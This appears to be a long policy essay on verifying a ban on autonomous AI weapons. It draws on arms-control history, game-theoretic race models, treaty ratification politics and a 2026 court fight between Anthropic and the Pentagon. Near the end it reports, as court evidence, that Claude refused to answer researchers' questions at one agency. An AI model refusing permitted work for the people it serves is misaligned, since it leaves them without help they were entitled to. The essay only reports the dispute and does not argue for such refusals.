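Suppose A's satellites and spies would detect only 5% of B's attempts to break the ban. Inspectors raise this to 40%, but they also learn where B keeps its air defences, so A can now expect 63 from a conflict and B only 27. The minimum detection rate the deal needs rises to about 25%, which is still below 40%, so the deal works. If the inspectors learned so much that A could expect 70, the deal would fail even if they caught every attempt, because in this example it requires A's expectation to stay below about 67.

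Sceptics who worry about detection are asking whether a state would disclose enough to reveal cheating. Coe and Vaynman add that a state may reject a deal because monitoring would disclose too much. In their model, if monitoring revealed nothing else of military use, some deal would always be possible, however much the monitored state stood to gain by cheating. They also show in an appendix that, without a deal, a state stays closed even when its rival already knows it is arming, because openness would weaken it in a conflict. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence that a state is cheating.

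### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to make sure Iraq gave up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended these programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which had concealed the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him from assassins. The United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

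In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites important to the regime's security. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman, drawing heavily on research by Gregory Koblentz, conclude that the two countries would have avoided the war if Iraq could have allowed inspections without endangering the regime. The recordings are good evidence of why Iraq resisted. The claim about the war is much weaker, because Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and gave them wide access, including to palaces, and the United States still invaded four months later.

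Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could check compliance with the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 without inspectors. Aircraft were harder to check, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors had monitored Germany after 1919, and France wanted similar checks for everyone. Britain refused. Its Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover how far stocks of war material had dwindled, and the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers worried as much about France as about enemies, because France might stop believing that Britain could defend it against Germany. These statements come from private cabinet papers, so the officials were probably giving their real reasons.

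A 1951 CIA report described the same problem in disarmament talks with the Soviet Union, where thorough inspections would make concealment harder but expose more American secrets. Most later agreements covered weapons that satellites could count. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was an exception because these missiles moved on vehicles and were easy to hide. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides settled on narrower access. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of the others.

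Soviet leaders also came to see inspection as less dangerous. According to Coe and Vaynman, they decided that their generals were objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. A government may therefore sincerely overestimate the danger of inspection. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West in any case, so the sensor and the narrower access may not have been the only reasons for the treaty.

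The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but there are only a few of them, and Coe and Vaynman chose them. The documents show that officials in very different periods worried about the trade-off. They are weaker evidence that the trade-off decided the outcome, since governments that refused inspection usually had other quarrels.

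In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that international inspectors had visited for years. Iranian officials accused the inspectors' agency of helping the attackers, and Iran suspended cooperation with it. Both attackers had extensive intelligence of their own and may not have needed anything from the inspectors, but a government deciding whether to open its drone factories to inspection would probably remember that Iran's inspected sites were later bombed.

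### Which technologies are hardest to control

The trade-off is harsher for some weapons than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the differences by two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how engineers develop it, how armies deploy it and how fast someone could convert a civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which tends to increase as it gets cheaper.

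Inspectors need more access when the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, because they have to look more closely to tell them apart. When a technology is widely used, inspections also expose unrelated secrets, so a state will accept less access. Inspectors in a civilian drone factory might learn how it makes its power systems, which a competitor would like to copy. They might also learn how many military drones it could produce in wartime, which would help an enemy decide whether to bomb it.

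Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 weapon technologies. Some changed category over time, so there are 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range missiles from 1970. States could agree limits with various kinds of monitoring | 16 cases, including warships and combat aircraft. States relied on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
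| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. States sometimes accepted intrusive inspections of a narrow activity | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and satellites from 1970. States agreed almost no limits |

Nuclear technology shows why integration matters. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors need to go inside, but they learn little there about the country's tanks and aircraft. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they raised no concerns about wider military secrets.

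Vaynman and Volpe place a technology in a "dead zone" for arms control when it has many uses and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. The Soviet Union wanted the American space shuttle to count as an anti-satellite weapon, and American officials struggled to find a way to prove it wasn't one. Talks on banning such weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. In the 1980s, however, the Reagan administration also wanted to develop missile defences in space, which gave it a reason unrelated to inspection for avoiding a ban. The only treaty in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors and did not stop the Soviet biological weapons programme.

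The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later agreement to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to changes in the missiles, which by then sat in underground silos and no longer looked like space rockets. Both developments happened in the same years, so we can't tell from this history which mattered more.

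### Where AI belongs

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Military AI will probably look like civilian AI from outside, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. It will also be part of so many weapons and products that states will not dare to allow this. Vaynman and Volpe call these obstacles insurmountable and suggest that states might do better to regulate how armies behave than what they possess, although violations would then be discovered only after the damage was done.

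This is a forecast, and AI is not among the 24 technologies they studied, because they excluded anything that merely improves other weapons, which is how they describe AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that at least one kind of AI lies outside the dead zone. It says a project to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. Such a project would need data centres and chips on a scale that few states could afford, which is also why compute monitoring might detect it.

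Attack drones have neither advantage. A ban on autonomous drones may be even harder to check than the table suggests, because the forbidden and permitted versions are both military. Inspectors who examined the code to see whether a drone can attack by itself would also learn how well the army's lawful drones recognise vehicles and cope with jamming.

### A cartel to make military AI recognisable

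States partly choose how much their military technology differs from civilian technology. The United States and the Soviet Union once launched missiles and space rockets from similar pads. They then put the missiles in silos to protect them from attack, which had the side effect of making them easy to count.

Vaynman and Volpe want states to do something similar with AI on purpose. Their chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, proposes an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Members would build recognisable features into military AI, such as a hidden digital mark, special chips or separate networks. They might also require military systems to explain their decisions and include checkpoints of the kind Mittelsteadt proposed. Regular audits would confirm that the features were present and working. States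 outside the group would have to adopt the same features to buy advanced military AI from its members.

The model for this is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear exports to countries that do not accept safeguards. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that one country could impose such rules on AI, noting that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek kept making competitive models despite American limits on chip sales. They think companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing markets to rivals that had joined. Governments could also share the cost of compliance, as they do in the scheme that certifies diamonds as free of links to armed conflict.

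A cheat can leave the mark off. The missing mark might itself be a breach, like a missing glass box in Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, but only if investigators could prove whose weapon it was. The mark would also show only that a drone's software is military, which nobody doubts, and not whether the drone can attack without a person. The cartel would have little control over the cheapest weapons, since Russian drones already run on hobbyist computers and a recognition program that anyone can download.

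Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge in a footnote that the cartel idea depends on several conditions: no member can keep a secret advantage for long, the advantage from cheating is limited, and the rules do not expose company secrets that would weaken a member's wider position. Autonomous drones seem to fail at least the first two, because a state could hide an autonomous mode until a war began and might then gain a great deal from it. The audits would also bring back the disclosure problem that the cartel is supposed to avoid. The chapter leaves the detailed rules to a later study, so it is too early to say how intrusive they would be.

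Countries outside the group might also resent it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group barred India from sensitive technology until 2008, and many governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons would not be founding members of a cartel. A small group could still be useful for large military systems like Maven, because a few companies supply the models and armed forces want those companies' support.

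### Ways to reveal less

Negotiators have often tried to reduce the burden of inspection instead of giving up on it, sometimes with simple limits. The Korean armistice let inspectors count weapons only at designated ports of entry. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe restricted when and where inspectors could go, and the 1987 missile treaty ended its inspections after a set period.

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further with managed access. If one member suspects another, it can request a "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not, by inspectors from an international body in The Hague. The host may cover equipment, remove papers, switch off computers and limit inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to chemical weapons. Vaynman and Volpe note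 that chemical companies pressed for limits like these to protect their trade secrets, and the same fears came up when the US Senate considered ratification.

The convention's routine inspections have worked well. Inspectors have made thousands of visits to chemical plants, and by July 2023 they had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. They can set their chemical analyser to a "blinded" mode that reports only substances on the treaty's lists, so it does not reveal the company's other products. But in the treaty's first 25 years no member requested a challenge inspection, even though Syria joined in 2013 and investigators later blamed its air force for several chemical attacks. That record therefore shows that managed access works at declared sites, but includes no test of it in challenge inspections, for which it was mainly designed.

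Managing inspectors' access to a drone's software would be harder than managing their access to a chemical plant. A nerve agent and a company's secret pesticide are different molecules, so inspectors can use an instrument that detects only the nerve agent. In a drone, the same lines of code may contain both the secret and the possible violation.

Sealed records, such as those from Gubrud and Altmann's apparently untested recorders, let a state postpone disclosure. In 2019 Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a similar method for declarations. A state would write a full list of its weapons and sites, publish only hashes of the entries, and reveal the entries one at a time as trust grew. This would suit a state that fears handing over a list of targets, but the hashes would not show whether the list was true, so inspectors would still have to compare the entries with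 what they found. No state is known to have used the method in a treaty.

The least revealing evidence is a plain yes or no. The sensor in the 1987 missile treaty gave something close to this, and physicists have since worked on a stricter version for nuclear warheads. In a scheme that Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published in 2014, inspectors fire neutrons through a warhead at a set of detectors. The host secretly loads each detector with counts beforehand, so that a genuine warhead will bring them all to the same total. If a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to one detector and 450 to another, the host loads them with 700 and 550. The inspectors see about 1,000 on every detector and learn only that the warhead is genuine. The host can't safely load the detectors to suit a fake, because the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the suspect warhead and which to use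 on a warhead they know is real. A team at Princeton demonstrated the method in 2016 with metal cubes in place of warheads, but no treaty uses it.

A cryptographic proof for a drone would show that its software cannot launch an attack without a person's command, while keeping the software secret. Cryptographers can already prove that a secret neural network produced a particular answer, though usually only for small networks. Proving that a program will never do something is much harder.

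A neutral inspector could in principle solve the problem by seeing everything and reporting only whether the state complied. Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides would have to trust the inspector to keep secrets and report violations. Many governments would find such trust difficult after the CIA used inspection teams in Iraq to spy.

### Whether knowledge of a rival's progress calms a race

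Even if a state could disclose its progress safely, its rivals might react badly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race that openness intensifies, although governments often hope openness will calm an arms race by dispelling exaggerated fears.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

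Suppose two bitter rivals (e = 1) have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0, and both know it. If the leader took full precautions, it would score 0.4. The follower could beat that with a safety level just under 0.6, and would prefer a nearly 60% chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore cuts its safety level to 0.4 and scores 1.0. The follower could now win only by abandoning all precautions, which would guarantee a disaster, so it gives up and the leader wins with a 60% chance of disaster.

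If the teams know only their own capability, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), which here is x/2 when µ is 2. If they know nothing, not even how capable they are themselves, each chooses µ/(en), which is 2/(1 × 2) = 1, or complete safety. Averaged over all the capabilities two teams might have, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Bitter rivals, skill matters a lot (e = 1, µ = 2) | Friendlier rivals, skill matters little (e = 0.2, µ = 0.2) |
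|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 89% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Between bitter rivals, each extra piece of information makes the race more dangerous. A leader who learned it was at least 1 ahead could take full precautions, but when µ is 2, the gap is smaller than that in three races out of four. Friendlier rivals are safer when they know everyone's capability than when each knows only its own, though this may be partly an oddity of the formula. With µ at 0.2, the formula still gives a risk of about 87% when enmity is zero and nobody gains by beating a rival.

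The model also leaves out most of what governments do in a race. The teams choose their safety level once, the highest score always wins, and nobody can respond to a rival or negotiate. Some experimental evidence suggests that a team's position in the race matters. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)* had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and found that falling behind drove unsafe choices. People playing a game in a laboratory may behave differently from a defence ministry.

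In 2024, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager modeled how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) cite that work in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and make a more basic change by letting the rivals watch each other and adjust over time. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

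Profits grow at a rate α with a firm's own progress and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. Starting level with safety research, the firms do at least as well by keeping pace with it as by racing if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β),

where λ is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as bad as it really is. With invented values of 0.25 for g and 0.4 a year for α − β, this comes to 0.3 a year, or about a 26% chance of disaster in the first year. Firms that care only about profit would thus tolerate a great deal of danger before they preferred to slow down together.

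Once the danger is high enough, secrecy becomes the problem, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build up a lead before its rival reacts. With g at 0.25, a firm that secretly raced for two months would gain a month and a half of full-speed progress on a rival that kept pace with safety research. In eight months it would gain six. Fudenberg and Koh therefore find that hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain. This is compatible with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that information about a rival is dangerous, because their teams are in a race that nobody can stop and have no agreement to protect. Rivals trying to hold each other to a slower pace need that information.

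Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, worries more about war than accidents. In the 2025 collection, she argues that the most dangerous period is the one before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI is, roughly, AI that can reason and plan across many fields. During that period, states cannot tell how far their rivals have come or what they intend, so they assume the worst and may strike early. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would prefer faster development, with enough published tests and data on computing for governments to follow one another's progress.

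Kreps acknowledges that a state that disclosed its progress while its rival did not could end up at a disadvantage, and that China might expect secrecy to give it a lead. She also notes that opaque systems just short of AGI could fail unpredictably. Her argument rests on historical comparison, which does not entirely support it. By October 1962, satellites had given the United States a fairly good idea of how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had, but the Cuban missile crisis still happened, partly because the Soviet Union knew it was behind.

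In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues that speed itself is the danger. He notes that companies which once held back new models for months now often give outside testers a few days or weeks, and that three leading developers have written policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. This is close to what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman predicted. Kreps may be right about wars that start by mistake and Brundage about accidents. If so, the same disclosure could make such wars less likely and accidents more likely.

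### From a race for general AI to a ban on weapons

Unlike a race to AGI, a race to build autonomous weapons has no finishing line. An army that falls behind can copy a captured drone or wait for the enemy's design to become obsolete, so it has less reason to risk everything to be first. But the race also lacks the shared disaster that encourages restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The most likely victims of a badly tested drone are civilians or the army's own soldiers, and a government at war may accept those deaths.

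The dangers of a close race and of hidden progress probably also apply to AI weapons. An army that learned its rival was a few months from deploying autonomous swarms might cut short its own tests, especially if it expected a war soon. Hidden progress gives other states less warning of a breakout.

However, verifying a ban requires less information than states reveal in an arms race. Other states need to know whether a person controls each attack, but not how well the software recognises a tank in fog. The annual form suggested earlier includes both kinds of information. Its list of the targets that a state's software can recognise would show a rival how advanced the software is, whereas the number of trained operators would reveal the rough size of the force but very little about its software.

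## Interests within states that resist disclosure

People within a government disagree about what the country should reveal, and several of them can stop a deal. A government might decide that it could safely declare how many drone operators it has, then fail to do so because the army will not release the figure or parliament rejects the treaty. Formulas about cheating and arms races leave out these disagreements because they represent a state as a single player with one set of interests.

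### Bargaining at two tables

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) compares a leader in international talks to someone playing a game at two tables. Foreign leaders sit at one table, and legislators, government agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers sit at the other. An agreement has to succeed at both. Putnam calls approval at the domestic table "ratification" even when nobody votes, so an army that refuses to carry out an agreement has in effect rejected it.

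Putnam calls all the agreements that would win approval at home a country's "win-set". Two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap. Suppose countries A and B are negotiating how many inspections of drone bases each will accept per year, with the same number for both. A's parliament would reject fewer than 20 because too much cheating would go unnoticed, and A's army would block more than 40. In B the limits are 10 and 30. Any number from 20 to 30 would satisfy both.

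If B's drone makers persuade their parliament to accept no more than 22 inspections, a deal is still possible, and B's negotiator can truthfully refuse anything higher. If they get the limit down to 15, no number is acceptable to both states. Domestic opposition can therefore help a negotiator until it makes agreement impossible. In the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

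Putnam also distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, in which it meant to comply but could not get its own side to agree. An inspector who found an undeclared autonomous mode on a drone might not be able to tell whether the president had lied or a drone unit had installed the software without asking. Putnam notes that a government that cheats has a reason to present its defection as involuntary.

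Foreign pressure can also help one side in a domestic argument. At the 1978 Bonn summit, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to extra stimulus worth 1% of national output. He privately favoured it, but his finance ministry and the central bank opposed it, and he "let himself be pushed". Officials who want stricter testing of autonomous weapons might similarly welcome a treaty that required their own army to do it.

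### Who could block an inspection

For a ban on AI weapons, the people around the domestic table would probably include these:

| Group | What it could gain from inspection | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | Warning that a rival is preparing a breakout | Secrecy about tactics, stocks and weak points, and the freedom to change a weapon's mode in wartime |
| Intelligence agencies | Foreign records to compare with their own information | Sources they expose when they accuse a cheat; spies may also come in with the inspectors |
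| Arms makers | Orders for recorders and redesigned weapons | Designs, and sales of anything the treaty forbids |
| AI companies | Limits that their competitors must also follow | Details of their models, customers' data and perhaps military contracts |
| Legislatures | Information about their own armed forces as well as the rival's | Some control over what happens on national territory |
| Voters | A lower risk of war and less military spending | Jobs in some places, and security if the rival cheats |

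Disclosure would harm a few organisations that know what they stand to lose, while spreading its benefits over a whole population. A company whose guidance software might leak will probably lobby harder against disclosure than a voter will lobby for it, since the voter would be only slightly safer.

Some groups, such as legislatures, may also insist on searching a rival's factories but object when the rival asks to search factories in their own country. In 1988, Secretary of State George Shultz told colleagues that Washington had to weigh how much intrusion it required of Moscow against the effect on American security, according to minutes quoted in Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*.

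Gallagher's *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* describes how opponents of a treaty set conditions for domestic approval that no negotiating partner could accept, and how they use technical claims that nobody can disprove to justify objections they hold for other reasons. A demand for perfect verification of drone software could be sincere, or it could be a way to prevent a ban without opposing it openly. One way to tell is to ask what evidence the objector would accept.

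### The Senate and chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention had unusual support from the companies that would be inspected under it. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 193 members had more than 90% of American capacity to produce basic chemicals, supported it for over a decade. So did the associations of drug makers and biotechnology companies, according to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997) reported that an executive of the manufacturers' association complained that senators acted surprised every time they heard of this support.

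The association's president, Fred Webber, told a Senate hearing that it had at first shared many of the critics' worries, especially about trade secrets. It then helped write the rules for inspections and records and tested them repeatedly in practice (testimony in FAS's *Industry, business support CWC*). Companies also had a commercial motive, because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. President Bill Clinton (1997) warned that staying out could cost American firms hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. That was perhaps 1% of the industry's $60 billion in exports, but by then joining cost the industry little.

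Opponents were unconvinced, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the treaty in its full title as unverifiable, unenforceable and a burden to business. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26 (Congressional Research Service, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2002), seven votes more than the two-thirds it needed.

The U.S. Senate (1997) attached 28 conditions. One of them holds that the treaty serves American interests only if every member complies strictly, as measured "by performance and not by efforts, intentions, or commitments to comply". A rival's sincere promise would count for nothing under that standard. Other conditions, and the law that Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the treaty, made it harder for foreigners to measure America's own performance. The text of the law is on the U.S. Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.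 The main limits are:

- The president may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security.
- If the owner of a site objects to a challenge inspection, officials need a criminal search warrant, for which a judge must find probable cause.
- Inspectors may not send samples to a laboratory outside the United States.
- Research, pricing, patent and personnel data are off limits unless the treaty itself requires them.
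- A company that loses trade secrets can sue the US government, which must disprove the claim once the company has made a plausible case.

An FBI agent must accompany every inspection team, but staff from the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not. Presumably companies did not want chemical weapons inspections to lead to fines for unrelated environmental or safety violations.

Some of the law's other limits, such as a maximum of 20 routine visits a year to certain lower-risk plants, are also in the treaty. The warrant requirement is also justified, since the Constitution protects private property against unreasonable searches. The president's right to refuse inspections is much harder to reconcile with the treaty, which obliges members to admit challenge inspections. Any other member could claim the same exception, and the United States would find it hard to object. *Stay the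 Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, called for dissuading Congress from interfering with verification.

These limits did not stop the treaty's main work. Inspectors verified the destruction of the American stockpile, which the government had declared and wanted to get rid of. The limits would matter most in a challenge inspection, but no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years.

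A ban on AI weapons would probably face all of these obstacles to disclosure. A judge might find probable cause for a search in a photograph of an undeclared nerve gas plant, but accusations about software would often rest on ambiguous evidence, such as a drone that flew without a radio signal. A rule that protected research data could also prevent inspectors from seeing training records and source code.

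Presidents can win support for a treaty by promising spending as well as by accepting conditions. *The Ratification Premium* describes how leaders get around domestic constraints by making deals with other members of the political elite. Barack Obama promised more than $80 billion for the nuclear weapons complex while seeking votes for the 2010 nuclear treaty with Russia. A future president might try to win over the army by offering to pay for more piloted drones with better computers. Those drones would also be the easiest to convert into AI weapons if the ban collapsed.

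### The biological protocol of 2001

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. The 2001 draft relied on declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspicious ones. On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told delegates in Geneva that the United States could not support the draft, and it never reached a vote in the Senate.

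Mahley objected that the biological weapons protocol would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and confidential business information at risk (Washington File, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). The US government was also worried about the protocol's effect on its preparations against biological attack and on existing export controls (Kellerhals, *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says*, 2001). It rejected both the draft and any further negotiation of such a protocol. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) called this a huge mistake based on illogical assessments.

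Inspections can reveal too little about cheats and still reveal too much about honest states. A cheat could leave a small laboratory off its declaration. The United States had a large biotechnology industry and extensive biodefence work, so it would have declared many sites and opened them to visitors. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, deterring a cheat required more monitoring than Washington would tolerate.

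American drug makers had backed the chemical treaty, but their association objected to routine visits under the biological protocol. Much of the difference comes from what an inspector could take away. A chemical company can show what it makes without revealing how, and inspectors can set their analyser to ignore everything except listed substances. A biotechnology company's most valuable secret may be a living microbe, and someone who got a few cells on a swab might be able to grow more. Companies also had less to gain from the protocol, because the United States already belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention and American firms did not face the loss of exports that had threatened chemical companies.

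The government also had secrets to protect, including an undeclared germ-production plant in Nevada that reporters revealed six weeks after Mahley's speech. Biodefence officials would have had a strong reason to resist visits even if every company had welcomed them.

Other countries decided not to finish the biological weapons protocol without the United States. Rissanen (2001), in *BWC AHG Struggles For A Way Forward*, described this as a decision not to "do a Kyoto". Days earlier, governments had agreed to go ahead with the Kyoto climate protocol without the United States. The biological weapons talks might have failed anyway, because some other governments were also holding out for changes that would have weakened the convention.

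Software makers are in much the same position as the biotechnology companies, because anyone who copies a trained model's file has the product. The software makers' interests could move closer to the chemical industry's if governments let them help design the inspections and barred non-members from buying advanced chips or models, as in the cartel Vaynman and Volpe describe.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

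In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to limit how the American military could use its model Claude. Its contracts prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. This chronology comes from a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

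No American company had publicly received such a label before. Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety and had given it no chance to respond. The company says AI models are not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon holds that a private company should not constrain military action, and government lawyers told the court that the restrictions could disable military systems during an operation, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026).

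Hegseth had acted under two laws, and the courts have ruled differently on each action. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, called his action under one law "illegal and baseless". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld his action under the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that this law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026).

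Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The company's supporters include former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians, while a think tank aligned with President Trump backs the Pentagon. On 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, though other federal agencies may use it.

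The Pentagon and Anthropic describe the limits differently. On 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on CNBC that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those limits would be much broader than a ban on lethal autonomous warfare, and American forces had used Claude in the Iran war to help identify targets.

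This contract dispute is only indirect evidence about a treaty. The Pentagon wanted to be free to do anything lawful. If the Senate ratified a ban, autonomous attacks would become unlawful, and a contract with Hegseth's wording would not permit them. Officers who object to a company's veto could still obey an act of Congress.

The dispute is more worrying for technical verification. The appeals court thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear a restriction that an outsider had built into its software and might change. Several proposals for verifying a ban would also build in restrictions. Mittelsteadt's checkpoints, for example, would block firing orders from unapproved software. Armed forces would worry that a checkpoint might fail in battle or that an enemy might learn to trigger it. They could at least test it beforehand and refuse later changes, which is difficult with a model that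 a company keeps updating.

Not every company has met the same resistance. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts allow no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also says companies should help inform such decisions, not make them alone. The Pentagon may therefore care as much about who makes the final decision as about the limit itself. The same article quotes Caroline Zier, an OpenAI strategist and former defence official, advising Washington to consider what information it could expect from China in exchange for its own. A company can therefore support limits on weapons and still be wary of disclosure.

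### Exceptions for security and trade secrets

The US government also withholds information about civilian AI from its own public. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which officials can test advanced models for up to 30 days before release. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not disclose information about the framework. The National Security Agency runs the tests, and the order deals with cybersecurity, so officials may fear that publishing the methods would help hackers or let developers prepare their models for the test. The secrecy also prevents foreign governments from learning from the framework how US officials judge a model.

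The December 2025 Geneva draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) has a similar exception to its voluntary exchange of practices on legal reviews, for "national security considerations or commercial restrictions on proprietary information". Each state would decide what falls under the exception, and a state that withholds something would not have to give the others anything in return.

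Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges a state that hides something from inspectors to offer other evidence about it. A similar duty in an AI weapons treaty might let a state withhold a drone's source code if it demonstrated, perhaps with sealed records, that an operator had ordered the drone's attacks. Diplomats could add this duty in 2027 or 2028.

### China and Russia

Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin could probably get a treaty through their legislatures quickly if they wanted it, whereas a US president needs the votes of 67 senators. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and a Chinese or Russian AI company would be very unlikely to sue the defence ministry over the use of its model.

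Leaders who face a weak legislature could reverse a treaty's ratification quickly. The United States, Russia and China all signed the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, after Putin raised the idea in early October. The lower house approved the change by 415 votes to none, and Putin signed the law on 2 November. China has never ratified the treaty, although its legislature would hardly refuse, so a weak legislature makes ratification easy only when the leadership wants it.

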